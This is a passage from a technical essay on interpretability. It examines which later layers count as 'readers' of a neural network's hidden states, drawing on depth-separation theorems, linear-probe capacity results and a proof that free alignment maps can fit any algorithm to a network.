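Another result in the same paper shows that a test that changes one position at a time can miss information the model uses, even when the reader is the whole remaining network. Some stories include a sentence stating that one character can see the other's actions, which can change the correct answer from "unknown" to a drink. Swapping the hidden states of that sentence changed the model's answer at layers 10 to 23, while swapping those of the question and answer changed it only after layer 31. Between layers 24 and 31, neither swap worked alone, but swapping both together did. Prakash and colleagues explain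 this by saying that the model has by then stored matching labels in both places, and that attention retrieves the information only when the labels match.

### How far information usually travels

Individual circuits don't show how often layers read information written many layers earlier. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, looked for a broader pattern in Llama 3.1 70B, using ten arithmetic word problems. They removed one layer's contribution and measured how much each later layer's contribution changed. In one version, they subtracted the contribution only from a single later layer's input, which comes close to testing whether that layer reads the earlier one directly. The layers that interacted were not necessarily close together.

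They also skipped a layer only for the words up to some point in the text and measured the effect on the words after that point. Layers in the first half of the model had a clear effect on later words. Layers in the second half had almost none, except for a few at the very top, though the second half still mattered for predicting the current word. This fits the Llama circuit, where the model has stored the details of the story by about the middle of the network and retrieves the drink at layers 52 to 56. If that pattern is general, much of the information used for later words is written in early layers and may be read many layers later.

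*From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) reports similar tests on models trained on protein sequences. Skipping early layers again changed later computation much more than skipping late ones. In the 15-billion-parameter version of ESM2, skipping a large fraction of the layers in the second half had little effect on the layers after them.

Both studies show that a reader should not be confined to nearby layers. But they measure how much a layer's output changes, not which variable the layer responds to, so they can't establish what any particular hidden state encodes.

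### Information stored for later words

A language model is trained to predict the next token, but its hidden state at one position could also help it predict later tokens. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, distinguish two possible reasons. The model may compute something now because it will be useful at a later position, which they call *pre-caching*. Or the features that help with the current prediction may also happen to be useful later, which they call *breadcrumbs*.

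To separate the two, they trained some models *myopically*. In ordinary training, an error at word 20 can change how the model processes word 5, because attention connects them. Myopic training blocks that influence. The model can still use information from word 5 when it processes word 20, but it isn't trained to compute anything at word 5 for that purpose.

They first built a task that rewards preparation. At each position $n$ the model receives a random number $x_n$ and a flag. Usually it only has to output $x_n$, but when the flag is on, it has to output

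$$\sum_{i=1}^{10} \sin(10\,x_{n-i}).$$

An efficient two-layer model can compute each sine when the number arrives and add up the last ten when the flag appears. The ordinary models did this, and a linear probe could recover $\sin(10x_n)$ after the first layer. When the flag was on only 1 percent of the time, any given sine had about a 90 percent chance of never being needed. The ordinary model's error was still only 0.096, while the myopic model's error was 1.10, only slightly better than the 1.26 of a model that always outputs zero.

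In this network, the block after the first layer is an attention block, which uses the stored sine at later positions. If the reader included only what that block computes at the position where the sine is stored, we would conclude that the sine is useless there.

The effect was smaller in natural language. A 124-million-parameter GPT-2 reached a loss of 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training, compared with 5.33 for a version that couldn't use earlier words. Most of the benefit of using earlier words therefore came from breadcrumbs. Wu and colleagues found that pre-caching became more important as models grew, up to the largest they tested, which had 2.8 billion parameters.

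Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, found a much larger gap in tiny models trained on children's stories, between 3.29 with myopic training and 2.53 without. The texts and models differ, so the two gaps aren't directly comparable. Simple grammatical features such as parts of speech were about as easy to decode from the myopic models as from ordinary ones, so pre-caching seems to matter for something other than basic syntax.

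Rofin and colleagues also studied a transformer trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Some squares make no difference to which moves are legal next, yet probes could still recover their contents better than chance. During training, errors on later moves pushed the model to represent these squares, as did a process they call *circuit sharing*. The same weights run at every position, so a feature that is useful at one position also appears at others. The error on the immediate next move had no detectable effect on whether the model represented these squares. A hidden state may therefore contain a feature that no later block reads from that position.

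In Gemma 2 2B, a larger language model, Rofin and colleagues removed individual features at one token and compared the effect on the immediate prediction with the effect on all later ones. The balance between the two effects varied widely across features, and features related to code and other formal structure were more likely to be extreme in either direction. But the features that mattered most for later predictions were not the ones that best helped a linear probe guess upcoming tokens, because a later position can use a feature that carries little information about which word will appear there.

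### The onion code

The choice between one layer and many is too simple for recurrent networks, which process a sequence by applying the same weights at every step. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained GRUs, a type of recurrent network, to read up to nine tokens and then repeat them. The smallest networks, with 48 or 64 units, learned the code mentioned earlier, which stores a token's identity as a direction and its position as a magnitude.

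A simplified model in the paper makes the mechanism easy to follow. If $x_1, x_2, x_3, \dots$ are the vectors for the tokens, the hidden state after reading them is

$$h = x_1 + 0.4\,x_2 + 0.16\,x_3 + \dots$$

For the sequence "a, b, b", the state contains 1 unit of "a" and 0.56 units of "b". The output layer picks the strongest token, "a". The network then receives "a" as its next input and subtracts it, which leaves "b" as the strongest. After it outputs "b" and subtracts 0.4 units, 0.16 units remain for the last "b". The factor has to be below 0.5 because all later tokens together must stay weaker than the current one. With a factor of 0.4, they add up to at most about 0.67 times the current token's strength. Csordás and his co-authors call this an *onion representation* because the network removes the tokens one at a time, like the layers of an onion.

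One step can therefore read only the outermost token. For the real networks with 64 units, they trained several kinds of decoder to recover the whole sequence from the final hidden state:

| Decoder | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Linear | 0.01 |
| MLP | 0.04 |
| GRU that doesn't receive its own outputs | 0.25 |
| GRU that receives its own outputs | 0.98 |

Both GRUs ran for many steps, so repetition alone wasn't enough. The successful GRU also chose a definite token at each step and used that choice to clean up the state. A deep enough feed-forward network could in principle imitate this procedure, but the trained MLP did not learn it.

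An analyst can decode the code, and the networks also use it. Csordás and his co-authors replaced a stored token by adding the difference between two learned token vectors, scaled for the position. The 64-unit networks then produced the edited sequence 87 percent of the time, compared with 1 percent after the best linear swap.

"The whole remaining network" is an ambiguous definition of the reader when a model feeds its outputs back in. The remaining network reads only the first token if it stops at the next output, but the entire sequence if it includes later steps and the tokens fed back to them.

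The evidence comes from small networks on a simple task, and the experiments did not include transformers. Networks with 512 or more units kept each position in its own linear subspace.

### Testing every later block separately

Someone who wants to keep the reader small can accept most of these examples and change the rule slightly. They can test each later block separately, not just the next one, and count a variable as readable if any single block can read it.

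The residual stream makes this version easy to define. The input to a later block $j$ is the original hidden state plus everything that the blocks in between have added:

$$h_j = h_\ell + \sum_{i=\ell}^{j-1} b_i(h_i).$$

Let $\delta$ be a change to $h_\ell$ that alters only the variable of interest. To test block $j$, we add $\delta$ to its input while holding the sum fixed, and check whether $b_j(h_j + \delta)$ differs from $b_j(h_j)$. No block in between processes the change first. To test reading at another word, we make the same change to what an attention block receives from the earlier position.

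This version can capture delayed reading. The heads in layers 7 and 8 of GPT-2 small could count as readers of a signal written in layer 0, and a block between layers 52 and 56 of Llama could count as the reader of the pointer. This version is still fairly strict because it tests each block separately. On the coloured line from the first section, an MLP block with ten ReLU units can bend its response in at most ten places. Testing 24 such blocks gives 24 chances to find a suitable response, but each response is still limited to ten bends.

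The gain from testing blocks beyond the next one comes almost entirely from using their frozen weights. If one retrains each block to extract the variable, all MLP blocks of the same size can compute the same functions, and so can all attention blocks. Testing one of each then gives nearly the same result as testing every later block.

With frozen weights, however, "can read" needs a threshold for how much a block's output must change. Each block begins by normalising its input and multiplying it by a matrix, so almost any change to the hidden state will alter its output a little. A state after the first layer of an 80-layer model has 158 later blocks (two per layer), each of which may also run at many later words. With that many tests, almost any change will probably count as readable by some block unless the threshold is high.

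A test that removes a block and measures only the final answer could miss a block that normally reads the variable, because other parts of the network can compensate. Measuring the change in the block's own output avoids this problem. When Wang and colleagues removed all three of the heads that copy "Mary" to the output, the correct name's lead fell by only 5 percent because other heads compensated. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* notes that such compensation varies from one input to another.

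### Blocks that decode together

The "any one block" version still misses variables that take several blocks to decode. Suppose a hidden state contains three independent features, $a$, $b$ and $c$, each equally likely to be 1 or −1, and we are interested in their product. One block computes $ab$ and adds it to the residual stream, and a later block multiplies this by $c$ to get $abc$. The first block's output carries no information about $abc$, because $c$ is equally likely to be 1 or −1. The later block can't compute $abc$ from the original state without the $ab$ that the first block supplies.

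Blocks in GPT-2 small also depend on each other in ways that removing one at a time doesn't reveal. The model could still do the name task well without any one MLP after the first layer, but it couldn't do the task without all of them. This could mean that the MLPs decode something jointly, or that several of them can replace one another. Testing combinations could help distinguish these explanations, but the 26 heads in the circuit alone have about 67 million subsets. When Wang and colleagues removed random subsets and whole groups of similar heads, their circuit behaved much like the full model. But when they searched for sets of heads that would expose problems, they found some whose removal affected the circuit and the full model very differently, by up to 87 percent of the original lead.

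This version also misses the onion code. Every step uses the same weights, so testing each step separately on the original state finds the first token every time.

A defender of the next-block limit can reply that joint decoding shouldn't count as reading. In the example with three features, the original state encodes $a$, $b$ and $c$, and the network computes their product later. On this view, the state encodes the product only after the first block has added $ab$, because a single block can then compute $abc$. This reply is reasonable for the product, which nobody would expect the network to have stored in advance. It is less convincing for the onion code, where the network stored the fifth token and later outputs it correctly, but needs several steps to decode it.

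## How much more can a deep reader decode than a single block?

The onion code is one case where many steps can decode something that a single step can't. How large this advantage can become depends on whether the reader's weights are retrained or frozen. If an analyst retrains the later layers, each added block can multiply the number of the reader's boundaries between hidden states. If the weights stay frozen, the later layers compute one fixed function, and adding blocks can lose information as well as extract it.

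### Bending and folding a line

A single block is already a capable reader. Two ReLU units can check whether two separately stored features match, and two are also enough when a hidden state stores two bits only as their sum $s$, which is 0, 1 or 2, and we want their exclusive-or, which is 1 when exactly one of the bits is 1:

$$\text{ReLU}(s) - 2\,\text{ReLU}(s-1).$$

The result is 0 when $s = 0$, 1 when $s = 1$, and $2 - 2 = 0$ when $s = 2$.

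Because each ReLU unit can bend the block's response only once along a line, $m$ units give at most $m + 1$ straight pieces. Adding blocks can do much better than adding units, as the *tent map* shows:

$$t(x) = 2\,\text{ReLU}(x) - 4\,\text{ReLU}(x - \tfrac{1}{2}).$$

This function rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1/2, then falls back to 0 as the input goes from 1/2 to 1. It folds the interval in half and stretches it back to its original length. Applying the function a second time folds the result again, which gives four straight pieces. Applying it $k$ times gives $2^k$ pieces and takes only $2k$ units. A network with one hidden layer needs at least $2^k - 1$ units to produce the same zigzag.

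| Applications ($k$) | Straight pieces | Units when composed | Units in one hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 6 | 7 |
| 11 | 2,048 | 22 | 2,047 |
| 12 | 4,096 | 24 | 4,095 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 40 | 1,048,575 |

This zigzag reads the alternating colours on the line from the first section. The eight inputs, numbered 0 to 7, sit at 0, 1/8, 2/8 and so on. Three applications of the tent map take input 3 from 3/8 to 3/4, 1/2 and then 1, and input 6 from 3/4 to 1/2, 1 and then 0. Every odd-numbered input ends at 1 and every even-numbered one at 0.

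An MLP block in GPT-2 small has 3,072 hidden units. A ReLU layer of that width can produce the zigzag for $k = 11$ but not for $k = 12$, while twelve blocks in sequence could produce the $k = 12$ zigzag with two units each. (GPT-2 uses a smoother function than ReLU, so the exact count doesn't carry over.) At $k = 12$ the single layer fails only partly. The correct label changes 4,095 times along the line and the layer's answer can change at most 3,073 times, so it gets at least 511 of the 4,096 points wrong, about one in eight. At $k = 20$ it gets nearly half the points wrong, barely better than guessing. Two layers of this width could produce the zigzag for $k = 22$ with eleven folds each.

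Telgarsky (2015), in *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks*, turned this example into a general theorem. If one function has $a$ straight pieces and another has $b$, their sum has at most $a + b$, but applying one to the output of the other can give $ab$. A network with $l$ layers of $m$ ReLU units therefore has at most $(2m)^l$ pieces, a limit that grows exponentially with depth. For every $k$, there are $2^k$ points that a network with $2k$ layers of two units classifies perfectly, while any network with $l$ layers and at most $2^{(k-3)/l - 1}$ units per layer gets at least a sixth of them wrong. Telgarsky (2016), in *Benefits of depth in neural networks*, extended the argument to other kinds of unit, including those that take a maximum.

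The pattern of 4,096 alternating colours is clearly a gerrymandered encoding, yet a retrained reader of twelve blocks can decode it, while a single block of ordinary width can't. If we count as readable anything the whole remaining network can decode after retraining, we accept at least some of the codes that the criterion was supposed to exclude.

### Steep codes

The tent code is fragile. At $k = 12$, moving the hidden state by 1/4,096 of the line changes the answer from 0 to 1. Many language models run in bfloat16, a number format whose values between 1/2 and 1 are 1/256 apart, so a single coordinate couldn't represent all 4,096 positions.

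Later theorems have the same limitation. Telgarsky compared networks of very different depths, while Safran (2026), in *Every Layer Counts*, proved that even one extra layer can make an exponential difference. For every depth $k$ of at least 2, there are functions of $d$ inputs that a network of depth $k + 1$ can compute with a width that grows only as $d^4$. On these functions, a network of depth $k$ has a squared error of at least 1/24 unless its width grows exponentially with $d$. But the inputs lie exponentially far from the origin, and scaling them down to an ordinary size would make the function exponentially steep, like the zigzag.

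Depth may matter much less for functions that change gently. Safran cites a result by Hsu and others about inputs spread evenly over the cube $[-1, 1]^d$. If a function's slope stays below a fixed limit, a network with one hidden layer can approximate it to any fixed accuracy with a width that grows only polynomially with $d$. Proving an exponential advantage for well-behaved functions at greater depths would settle long-standing open problems about Boolean circuits.

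A defender of the deep reader could therefore require readings to survive a little noise, which would exclude the tent code once $k$ is large. But this requirement might also exclude codes that networks use. In the simplified onion code, the ninth token has only $0.4^8$, or about 0.0007, of the first token's strength. Neighbouring points of the tent code at $k = 12$ are about 0.0002 apart, so a noise level that excludes the contrived tent code comes close to excluding the onion code too.

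### Depth in transformers

The theorems about ReLU networks don't cover attention, which benefits from depth for separate reasons. An attention block compares each position with the others only once, so a single layer must be large to do a task that requires comparing the results of earlier comparisons. The results below concern transformers that read input tokens, but they also apply to a retrained reader if the hidden state at each position still identifies its token.

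*InfoFlow* (Yu, Bao and colleagues, 2026) studies the task of measuring how close any two vectors in a sequence come to pointing in opposite directions. With two layers, the first can find the most nearly opposite partner for each vector, and the second can pick the best pair. The number of parameters needed grows only as $1/\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the permitted error, however long the sequence is. For 100 vectors, a single layer with one head of the same size needs a parameter count that grows at least as fast as $1/\varepsilon^{11}$. This bound weakens quickly for wider layers, though. With twelve heads of 64 dimensions, as in GPT-2 small, and 1,000 vectors, the exponent falls to about 0.25, which rules out very little.

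The gap is smaller for graph search. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) covers depth-first search, which follows one path through a network of nodes as far as it goes before backtracking. For $N$ nodes, one layer needs a size (heads times width times bits of precision) on the order of $N^2$, while about $N \log N$ is enough for two layers. For 1,000 nodes, that is roughly a million versus ten thousand, ignoring constant factors.

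Depth also helps with chained lookups, such as finding a book's author, then the author's employer, then the employer's city. Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, proved that a small transformer with $L + 1$ layers can chain $L$ lookups of a certain kind, while one with $L$ layers has to grow as a power of the prompt's length. This was the first such bound for multi-layer transformers that didn't rely on an unproven conjecture. But it describes growth as prompts become arbitrarily long, and it doesn't restrict models of realistic size. For two layers and a prompt of a million tokens, it rules out only transformers whose number of heads, head dimension and bits of precision multiply to about 1.06 or less, and every real transformer is larger than that.

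The best evidence at practical sizes comes from trained networks. *Knee-Deep in C-RASP* (Yang, Cadilhac and Chiang, 2025) trained transformers to recognise strings with a fixed number of alternating runs ("aabbba" has three). The paper proves that a transformer with $k$ layers that rounds its numbers to a fixed precision outside attention can handle $k + 2$ runs but not $k + 3$. The trained models closely matched this limit. With seven runs, accuracy was 49 percent for four layers and 100 percent for five. With ten runs, it was 77 percent for seven layers and 96 percent for eight.

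Training doesn't always find a solution that the architecture permits. Ten layers are enough for twelve runs in theory, but Yang and colleagues reached only 62 percent. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) likewise notes that Telgarsky's theorem doesn't guarantee that training will find the compact deep solution. So a retrained deep reader can also decode less than its architecture allows.

### When everything becomes readable

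A drawback of the maximum information principle is that a powerful enough probe gets the same results from every layer. A retrained reader would have the same drawback if every input produced a different hidden state and the reader could compute any function. It could then decode any property of the input from every layer, such as whether the text contains an odd number of letter e's, so the criterion would not exclude any property.

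The assumption about hidden states is close to true for language models. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that different prompts almost surely lead to different hidden states, both at the start of training and after any number of training steps. They treat the distance between two prompts' final states as a function of the model's weights. In a transformer built from smooth operations, this function is either zero for all weights or zero only for a vanishingly small set of them. Finding one choice of weights that separates the two prompts rules out the first case, and gradient descent almost surely never reaches the small set. The proof doesn't cover quantised models (which store numbers coarsely) or activation functions with kinks, such as ReLU. The researchers also made billions of comparisons in six real models and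 found no two prompts with the same state.

In practice, Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, reconstructed 97.5 percent of ten-token prompts exactly from the last-layer states of GPT-2 small. Their method guesses a token, runs the model to get the resulting hidden state, and adjusts the guess, which takes about half a minute per token. This confirms that the hidden states still contain the information, but the method runs the model's earlier layers repeatedly, whereas a stack of later blocks would have to extract the information in one pass.

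The assumption about the reader fails for any real network because there are far more properties to decode than ways to set the network's weights. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so there are about $10^{47}$ possible prompts of ten tokens and $2^{10^{47}}$ yes-or-no properties of them. GPT-2 small has about 124 million weights, which at 32 bits each can be set in at most $2^{4 \times 10^9}$ ways. Even if an analyst could retrain the entire model as the reader, the model could decode almost none of these properties. Telgarsky's 2016 paper contains a more precise version of this argument for networks of ReLU and similar units. If enough points are labeled at random, then almost certainly every setting of such a network's weights will get at least a quarter of them wrong. The number of points required grows roughly with the number of weights times the square of the number of layers.

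Nearly all of the excluded properties are random lists of answers that nobody would propose, so excluding them is less reassuring than it sounds. The contrived properties that people do propose follow rules, which a deep network may be able to compute. Testing the reader on new sentences doesn't rule these out either, because it detects a reader that has memorised its training labels but not one that has learned a rule such as counting letters.

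The problem is worst near the input. At the first hidden state, the remaining network is almost the whole model. If an analyst is allowed to retrain it, any variable that this architecture could learn to compute from text counts as encoded in the word embeddings. For example, the embeddings of a chess game's moves would encode the best reply if the network could learn to find it, which few people would want to say.

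### How readability changes with depth

A retrained reader never loses anything by gaining a block, as long as the new block can leave the hidden state alone. Take a reader made of $k$ blocks and a linear output that predicts the variable from the residual stream. Now add a block and set its last matrix to zero. The block then adds nothing to the stream, and the longer reader computes exactly what the shorter one did. If $V_k$ is the set of functions that $k$ blocks can compute under any weights, then

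$$V_k \subseteq V_{k+1}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad I_{V_k}(Z \to Y) \le I_{V_{k+1}}(Z \to Y).$$

In a network without a residual stream, a ReLU layer can still copy a number, because $x = \text{ReLU}(x) - \text{ReLU}(-x)$. This takes two units per number, so the guarantee may fail if a layer is too narrow. The guarantee also applies only to the best possible weights. In experiments by Yang and colleagues, accuracy on eleven runs fell from 96 percent with nine layers to 89 percent with ten, even though the deeper model could have copied the shallower one.

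Frozen readers have no such guarantee, because their blocks do whatever they learned to do. Suppose the residual stream carries two numbers, $u$ and $v$, and the next block contributes

$$-\text{ReLU}(u) + \text{ReLU}(-u) = -u$$

to the coordinate that holds $u$. That coordinate is then zero, and only $v$ remains. The block clearly responds to $u$, so the next-block reader can read it. A reader that includes the following block and looks only at the final state finds no trace of $u$. If the first block had also written the sign of $u$ somewhere else, the sign would survive but the size would not.

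If a variable counts as readable when any block in the reader responds to it, adding blocks can make more variables readable but never fewer. If the test uses only the final state or answer, as interchange interventions usually do, adding a block can make a readable variable unreadable. Frozen blocks can also make a variable easier to extract from the final state, but by the data processing inequality they can't restore a distinction that has been completely lost.

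The theorem by Nikolaou and colleagues suggests that differences between real prompts are rarely erased completely. In GPT-2 small, the smallest distances between the final-token states of different prompts even grew with depth. More often, a difference survives in a form that the remaining blocks hardly respond to, or it disappears when the model selects a single output token. The theorem concerns whole prompts, so it doesn't show that an analyst's change to one variable will leave a trace.

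Depth alone therefore doesn't enable a frozen reader to decode contrived codes. Twelve frozen blocks can decode the tent code only if their weights happen to fold the right line at the right places, and training wouldn't favor such weights unless the task required them. A frozen whole-remainder reader is thus much stricter than a retrained one, as long as the analyst can't also choose the alignment map.

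### What linear access costs

Interpretability researchers often use a linear probe, a reader even weaker than a single block. Two results from 2026 describe how much room the hidden state needs to keep information readable by a linear probe.

In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) considered a model with $m$ features, of which at most $r$ are active on any input. The hidden state is the sum of the active features' vectors, each multiplied by its feature's value. Classical results show that on the order of $r \log(m/r)$ dimensions are enough if the reader may use any decoding method. If each feature must be readable with a linear probe, the number of dimensions has to grow almost as fast as $r^2$, and $r^2 \log m$ is enough.

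A linear probe needs more dimensions because other features interfere with it. A probe for "cat" takes the dot product of the hidden state with one vector, and every other active feature whose vector overlaps with the probe's adds a small error. With $r$ active features, these errors all have the same sign in the worst case, so each overlap has to stay below about $\varepsilon/r$ to keep their total below $\varepsilon$. The overlaps between random vectors shrink only with the square root of the number of dimensions, so making them $r$ times smaller takes $r^2$ times as many dimensions. A non-linear decoder avoids this requirement by searching for a small set of features that together reproduce the hidden state.

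Adding a bias and a ReLU to the probe hardly helps. Garg and colleagues point out that an increasing function preserves order, so it can't separate two groups of values that no threshold separates. This limit applies to each hidden unit in an MLP block, but not necessarily to the whole block, which combines many units. Their result shows a gap between linear and non-linear readers, but they leave two-layer decoders to future work, so they don't show how much of that gap a single block could close.

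The quadratic requirement also comes from guaranteeing that the probes work for every possible combination of active features. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (Vompa, 2026) requires only that they work with high probability for a given combination, which takes on the order of $r \log m$ dimensions. For 10,000 features with 20 active, a permitted error of 0.5 and a failure rate of 1 percent, Vompa's formula gives about 2,300 dimensions if there is no other noise, while the construction by Garg and colleagues needs about 74,000. The hidden state of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model has 8,192 dimensions, so linear access is feasible if occasional errors are acceptable.

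Features could still be packed too tightly for linear probes to read. One non-linear method, matching pursuit, finds the feature that stands out most, subtracts it from the hidden state, and repeats this on what is left, much as the GRUs decode the onion code. Vompa cites a proof that transformers can carry out a related iterative method across their layers. A deep reader might therefore extract features that no linear probe could, even though the code is just a sum of vectors and so not gerrymandered. The proof only covers what transformers can compute, so it doesn't establish whether language models pack their features this tightly.

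### A feature hidden along another feature's direction

Sometimes a single non-linear step is enough to recover what a linear probe misses. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) gives an example with two features stored in one number, $h$. When active, the first feature adds 1 to $h$ and the second subtracts 1. Two ReLU units can read them as $\text{ReLU}(h)$ and $\text{ReLU}(-h)$, failing only when both features are active and cancel out. If each feature is active 1 percent of the time, this decoder explains about 99 percent of the variance, while the best linear decoder explains only half, however rare the features are.

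Something similar happens in a small network that BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses, released as a puzzle. The network takes a vector representing a short text, passes it through five layers, and predicts whether the text has each of eight features, such as mentioning food or a country. It is more than 95 percent accurate on all eight. At its second layer, which has 64 units, linear probes detect seven of the features almost perfectly. For "country", a linear probe ranks a text that mentions one above a text that doesn't only 48.7 percent of the time, which is no better than chance.

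The remaining layers give the right answer about whether a text mentions a country, so the representation must contain that information. The network stores "country" along nearly the same direction as "food". A text's position along the food direction is on one side of zero if it mentions food and on the other if it doesn't, and it is closer to zero if the text mentions a country. Squaring this position is enough to rank the texts correctly for "country" 97.6 percent of the time. The two features are statistically independent in the data, so the network isn't using one to predict the other.

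This example doesn't favour a deep reader over a single block, even though the whole remaining network, kept frozen, gets it right and a linear probe gets it wrong. A retrained probe with one hidden layer ranks the texts correctly 98.7 percent of the time. Two units in the next layer could compute the distance from zero along the food direction as $\text{ReLU}(p) + \text{ReLU}(-p)$, where $p$ is the position along that direction.

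## Why can any algorithm be found in any network when only the final output is checked?

Freezing the reader makes the test strict, but the analyst's choice of alignment map can undo that. Sutter and colleagues' theorem shows how far this can go if the map may be any invertible function. The proof leaves the network's weights unchanged and works even if very little of the network remains after the hidden state.

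### The theorem and its assumptions

Their Theorem 1 is that, for any algorithm and any network that meet the assumptions, there are alignment maps (one per layer) under which every interchange intervention on the network produces the output that the algorithm predicts. An intervention may replace several variables at once, using a different source input for each, but each replacement value must be one that the network produces on some input, possibly after an earlier swap.

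The theorem assumes that:

- The possible inputs are countable, meaning that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. Texts and digital images qualify.
- Different inputs produce different hidden states at every layer.
- The rest of the network can reach every output from every layer. For each possible answer, some hidden state makes that answer the clear winner.
- The network is large enough for the algorithm. Each variable can have a unit of its own, in layers that follow the order of the algorithm's steps, with at least one unit to spare in every layer.
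- The network solves the task.

The second assumption is safe for transformers. Sutter and colleagues proved it for models with random initial weights, and Nikolaou and colleagues extended the result to trained ones. The third assumption can fail in a language model. If a token's row in the readout matrix is a weighted average of other tokens' rows, one of those tokens always scores at least as high, so the first token can never have the single highest score. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that this rarely happens in practice.

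### Where the remaining network enters the proof

The proof is easiest to follow when all of the algorithm's variables belong to one layer. Let $F = f_L \circ \dots \circ f_\ell$ be the frozen remainder of the network, from that layer to the output.

The construction begins by giving every natural state a code. The map $\phi$ sends each natural state to a list of numbers, any one of which is enough to identify the state:

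$$h \neq h' \;\Rightarrow\; \phi(h)_i \neq \phi(h')_i \quad \text{for every coordinate } i.$$

Such codes exist because the natural states are countable and the real numbers are not, so each state can have its own number. One coordinate now stands for the algorithm's variable. To find the variable's value, we look up which input has that number and work out what the algorithm would compute on it. None of these steps uses the remaining network.

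An intervention takes this coordinate from the source and all the others from the base. The result, $z$, isn't the code of any natural state, because its coordinates point to two different inputs. The proof is therefore still free to decide which hidden state $\phi^{-1}$ assigns to $z$. The coordinates of $z$ reveal both inputs, and these determine the algorithm's answer, $y(z)$. The proof chooses

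$$\phi^{-1}(z) = \text{an unused hidden state } h \text{ for which } F(h) = y(z),$$

with a different $h$ for every $z$.

This step uses the frozen remainder of the network, but only its mapping from hidden states to answers matters. By the third assumption, at least one hidden state clearly leads to $y(z)$. Because the network is continuous, a small enough change to that state doesn't change the answer, so every state in some ball around it also leads to $y(z)$. The ball contains uncountably many points, but there are only countably many natural states and mixed codes, so some points in the ball are always unused. Finally, the proof extends $\phi$ to an invertible function on the rest of the space.

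If the algorithm has variables in several layers, the proof repeats these steps layer by layer. The spare unit in each layer then serves to keep a record of everything that happened earlier. Interventions never swap its coordinate, so the record remains even when an intervention replaces all the variables in the layer.

The fifth assumption covers inputs run without a swap. Applying $\phi$ and then $\phi^{-1}$ returns the original hidden state, so the network gives its usual answer, and the map can't correct that answer even if it is wrong.

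After a swap, the map identifies the two inputs, computes the algorithm's answer, and picks a hidden state that triggers this answer. The remaining network only turns that state into an output.

### An example with four inputs

Suppose the task is $x_1$ AND $x_2$, where each input is 0 or 1. The network's hidden layer has two units. The first, $\text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$, equals the answer. The second, $2x_1 + x_2$, numbers the inputs from 0 to 3. For the inputs 00, 01, 10 and 11, the natural states are therefore (0, 0), (0, 1), (0, 2) and (1, 3). The remaining network is a single threshold, which outputs 1 if the first unit is above 0.5 and does not use the second unit.

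An algorithm might store $x_1$ as a variable and later combine it with $x_2$. The network doesn't work this way, because nothing after the hidden layer combines anything. But by the theorem, some alignment map will still make the algorithm fit the network.

To build the map, let $\phi$ send input number $n$ to the code $(n, n)$. The first coordinate stands for the variable $x_1$, with 0 and 1 meaning "$x_1 = 0$", and 2 and 3 meaning "$x_1 = 1$". Combining the first coordinate of source $i$ with the second coordinate of base $j$ gives $(i, j)$. There are 16 such pairs, of which four are natural and 12 are new. The algorithm takes $x_1$ from the source and $x_2$ from the base, so it gives these answers:

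| Source | Base 00 | Base 01 | Base 10 | Base 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 (natural) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 01 | 0 | 0 (natural) | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 1 | 0 (natural) | 1 |
| 11 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 (natural) |

Three of the 12 new pairs need the output 1, and nine need 0. If $y_{ij}$ is the answer in the table, we can set

$$\phi^{-1}(i, j) = (y_{ij},\ 10 + 4i + j) \quad \text{for } i \neq j.$$

For example, putting the $x_1$ of input 10 into input 01 gives the code (2, 1), which $\phi^{-1}$ turns into the hidden state (1, 19). The first unit is above 0.5, so the network outputs 1, as the algorithm does. Putting the $x_1$ of input 00 into input 11 gives (0, 3), which becomes (0, 13), and the network outputs 0. The second unit serves only to keep the 12 new states distinct from each other and from the natural ones. The network's output matches the algorithm's in all 16 cases, so the interchange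 intervention accuracy (IIA) is 100 percent.

The same network also matches other algorithms. One of them checks whether the two inputs differ, then outputs 0 if they do and $x_1$ otherwise. For this algorithm, the output must be 1 for a different set of three pairs: source 00 with base 10, source 00 with base 11, and source 11 with base 10. To match it, we only have to change the look-up table and move some of the new states across the threshold. There are $2^{12} = 4{,}096$ ways to fill in the 12 new cells, and a suitable map exists for every one.

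### A deep reader and a free map

In this example, the next-block, bounded-depth and whole-remainder readers are all the same function, because only one threshold is left. An algorithm that the network doesn't use passes the check with any of them. The proof requires a remainder that can produce every output, but the remainder doesn't have to be deep, and a linear readout is usually enough.

A free alignment map and a deep retrained reader can therefore each make the criterion trivial. Limiting the number of blocks restricts how contrived a code a retrained reader can decode, but it doesn't solve the problem of a free map. The map does the decoding before the reader receives anything, so it can make even a single threshold appear to read any variable.

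Checking the next layer's hidden state instead of the final output, as a supporter of the next-block reader might suggest, adds nothing if a second free map decides how that layer stores the algorithm's variables. Suppose another layer follows the hidden layer in the example and doubles both units. The 16 hidden states lead to 16 different states in the new layer. A free map there can give each one its own code, and a look-up table can assign it whatever values the algorithm predicts. The proof uses much the same step to move from one layer to the next. The next layer must keep the mixed states distinct, but it doesn't have to compute anything with them.

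### What would block the construction?

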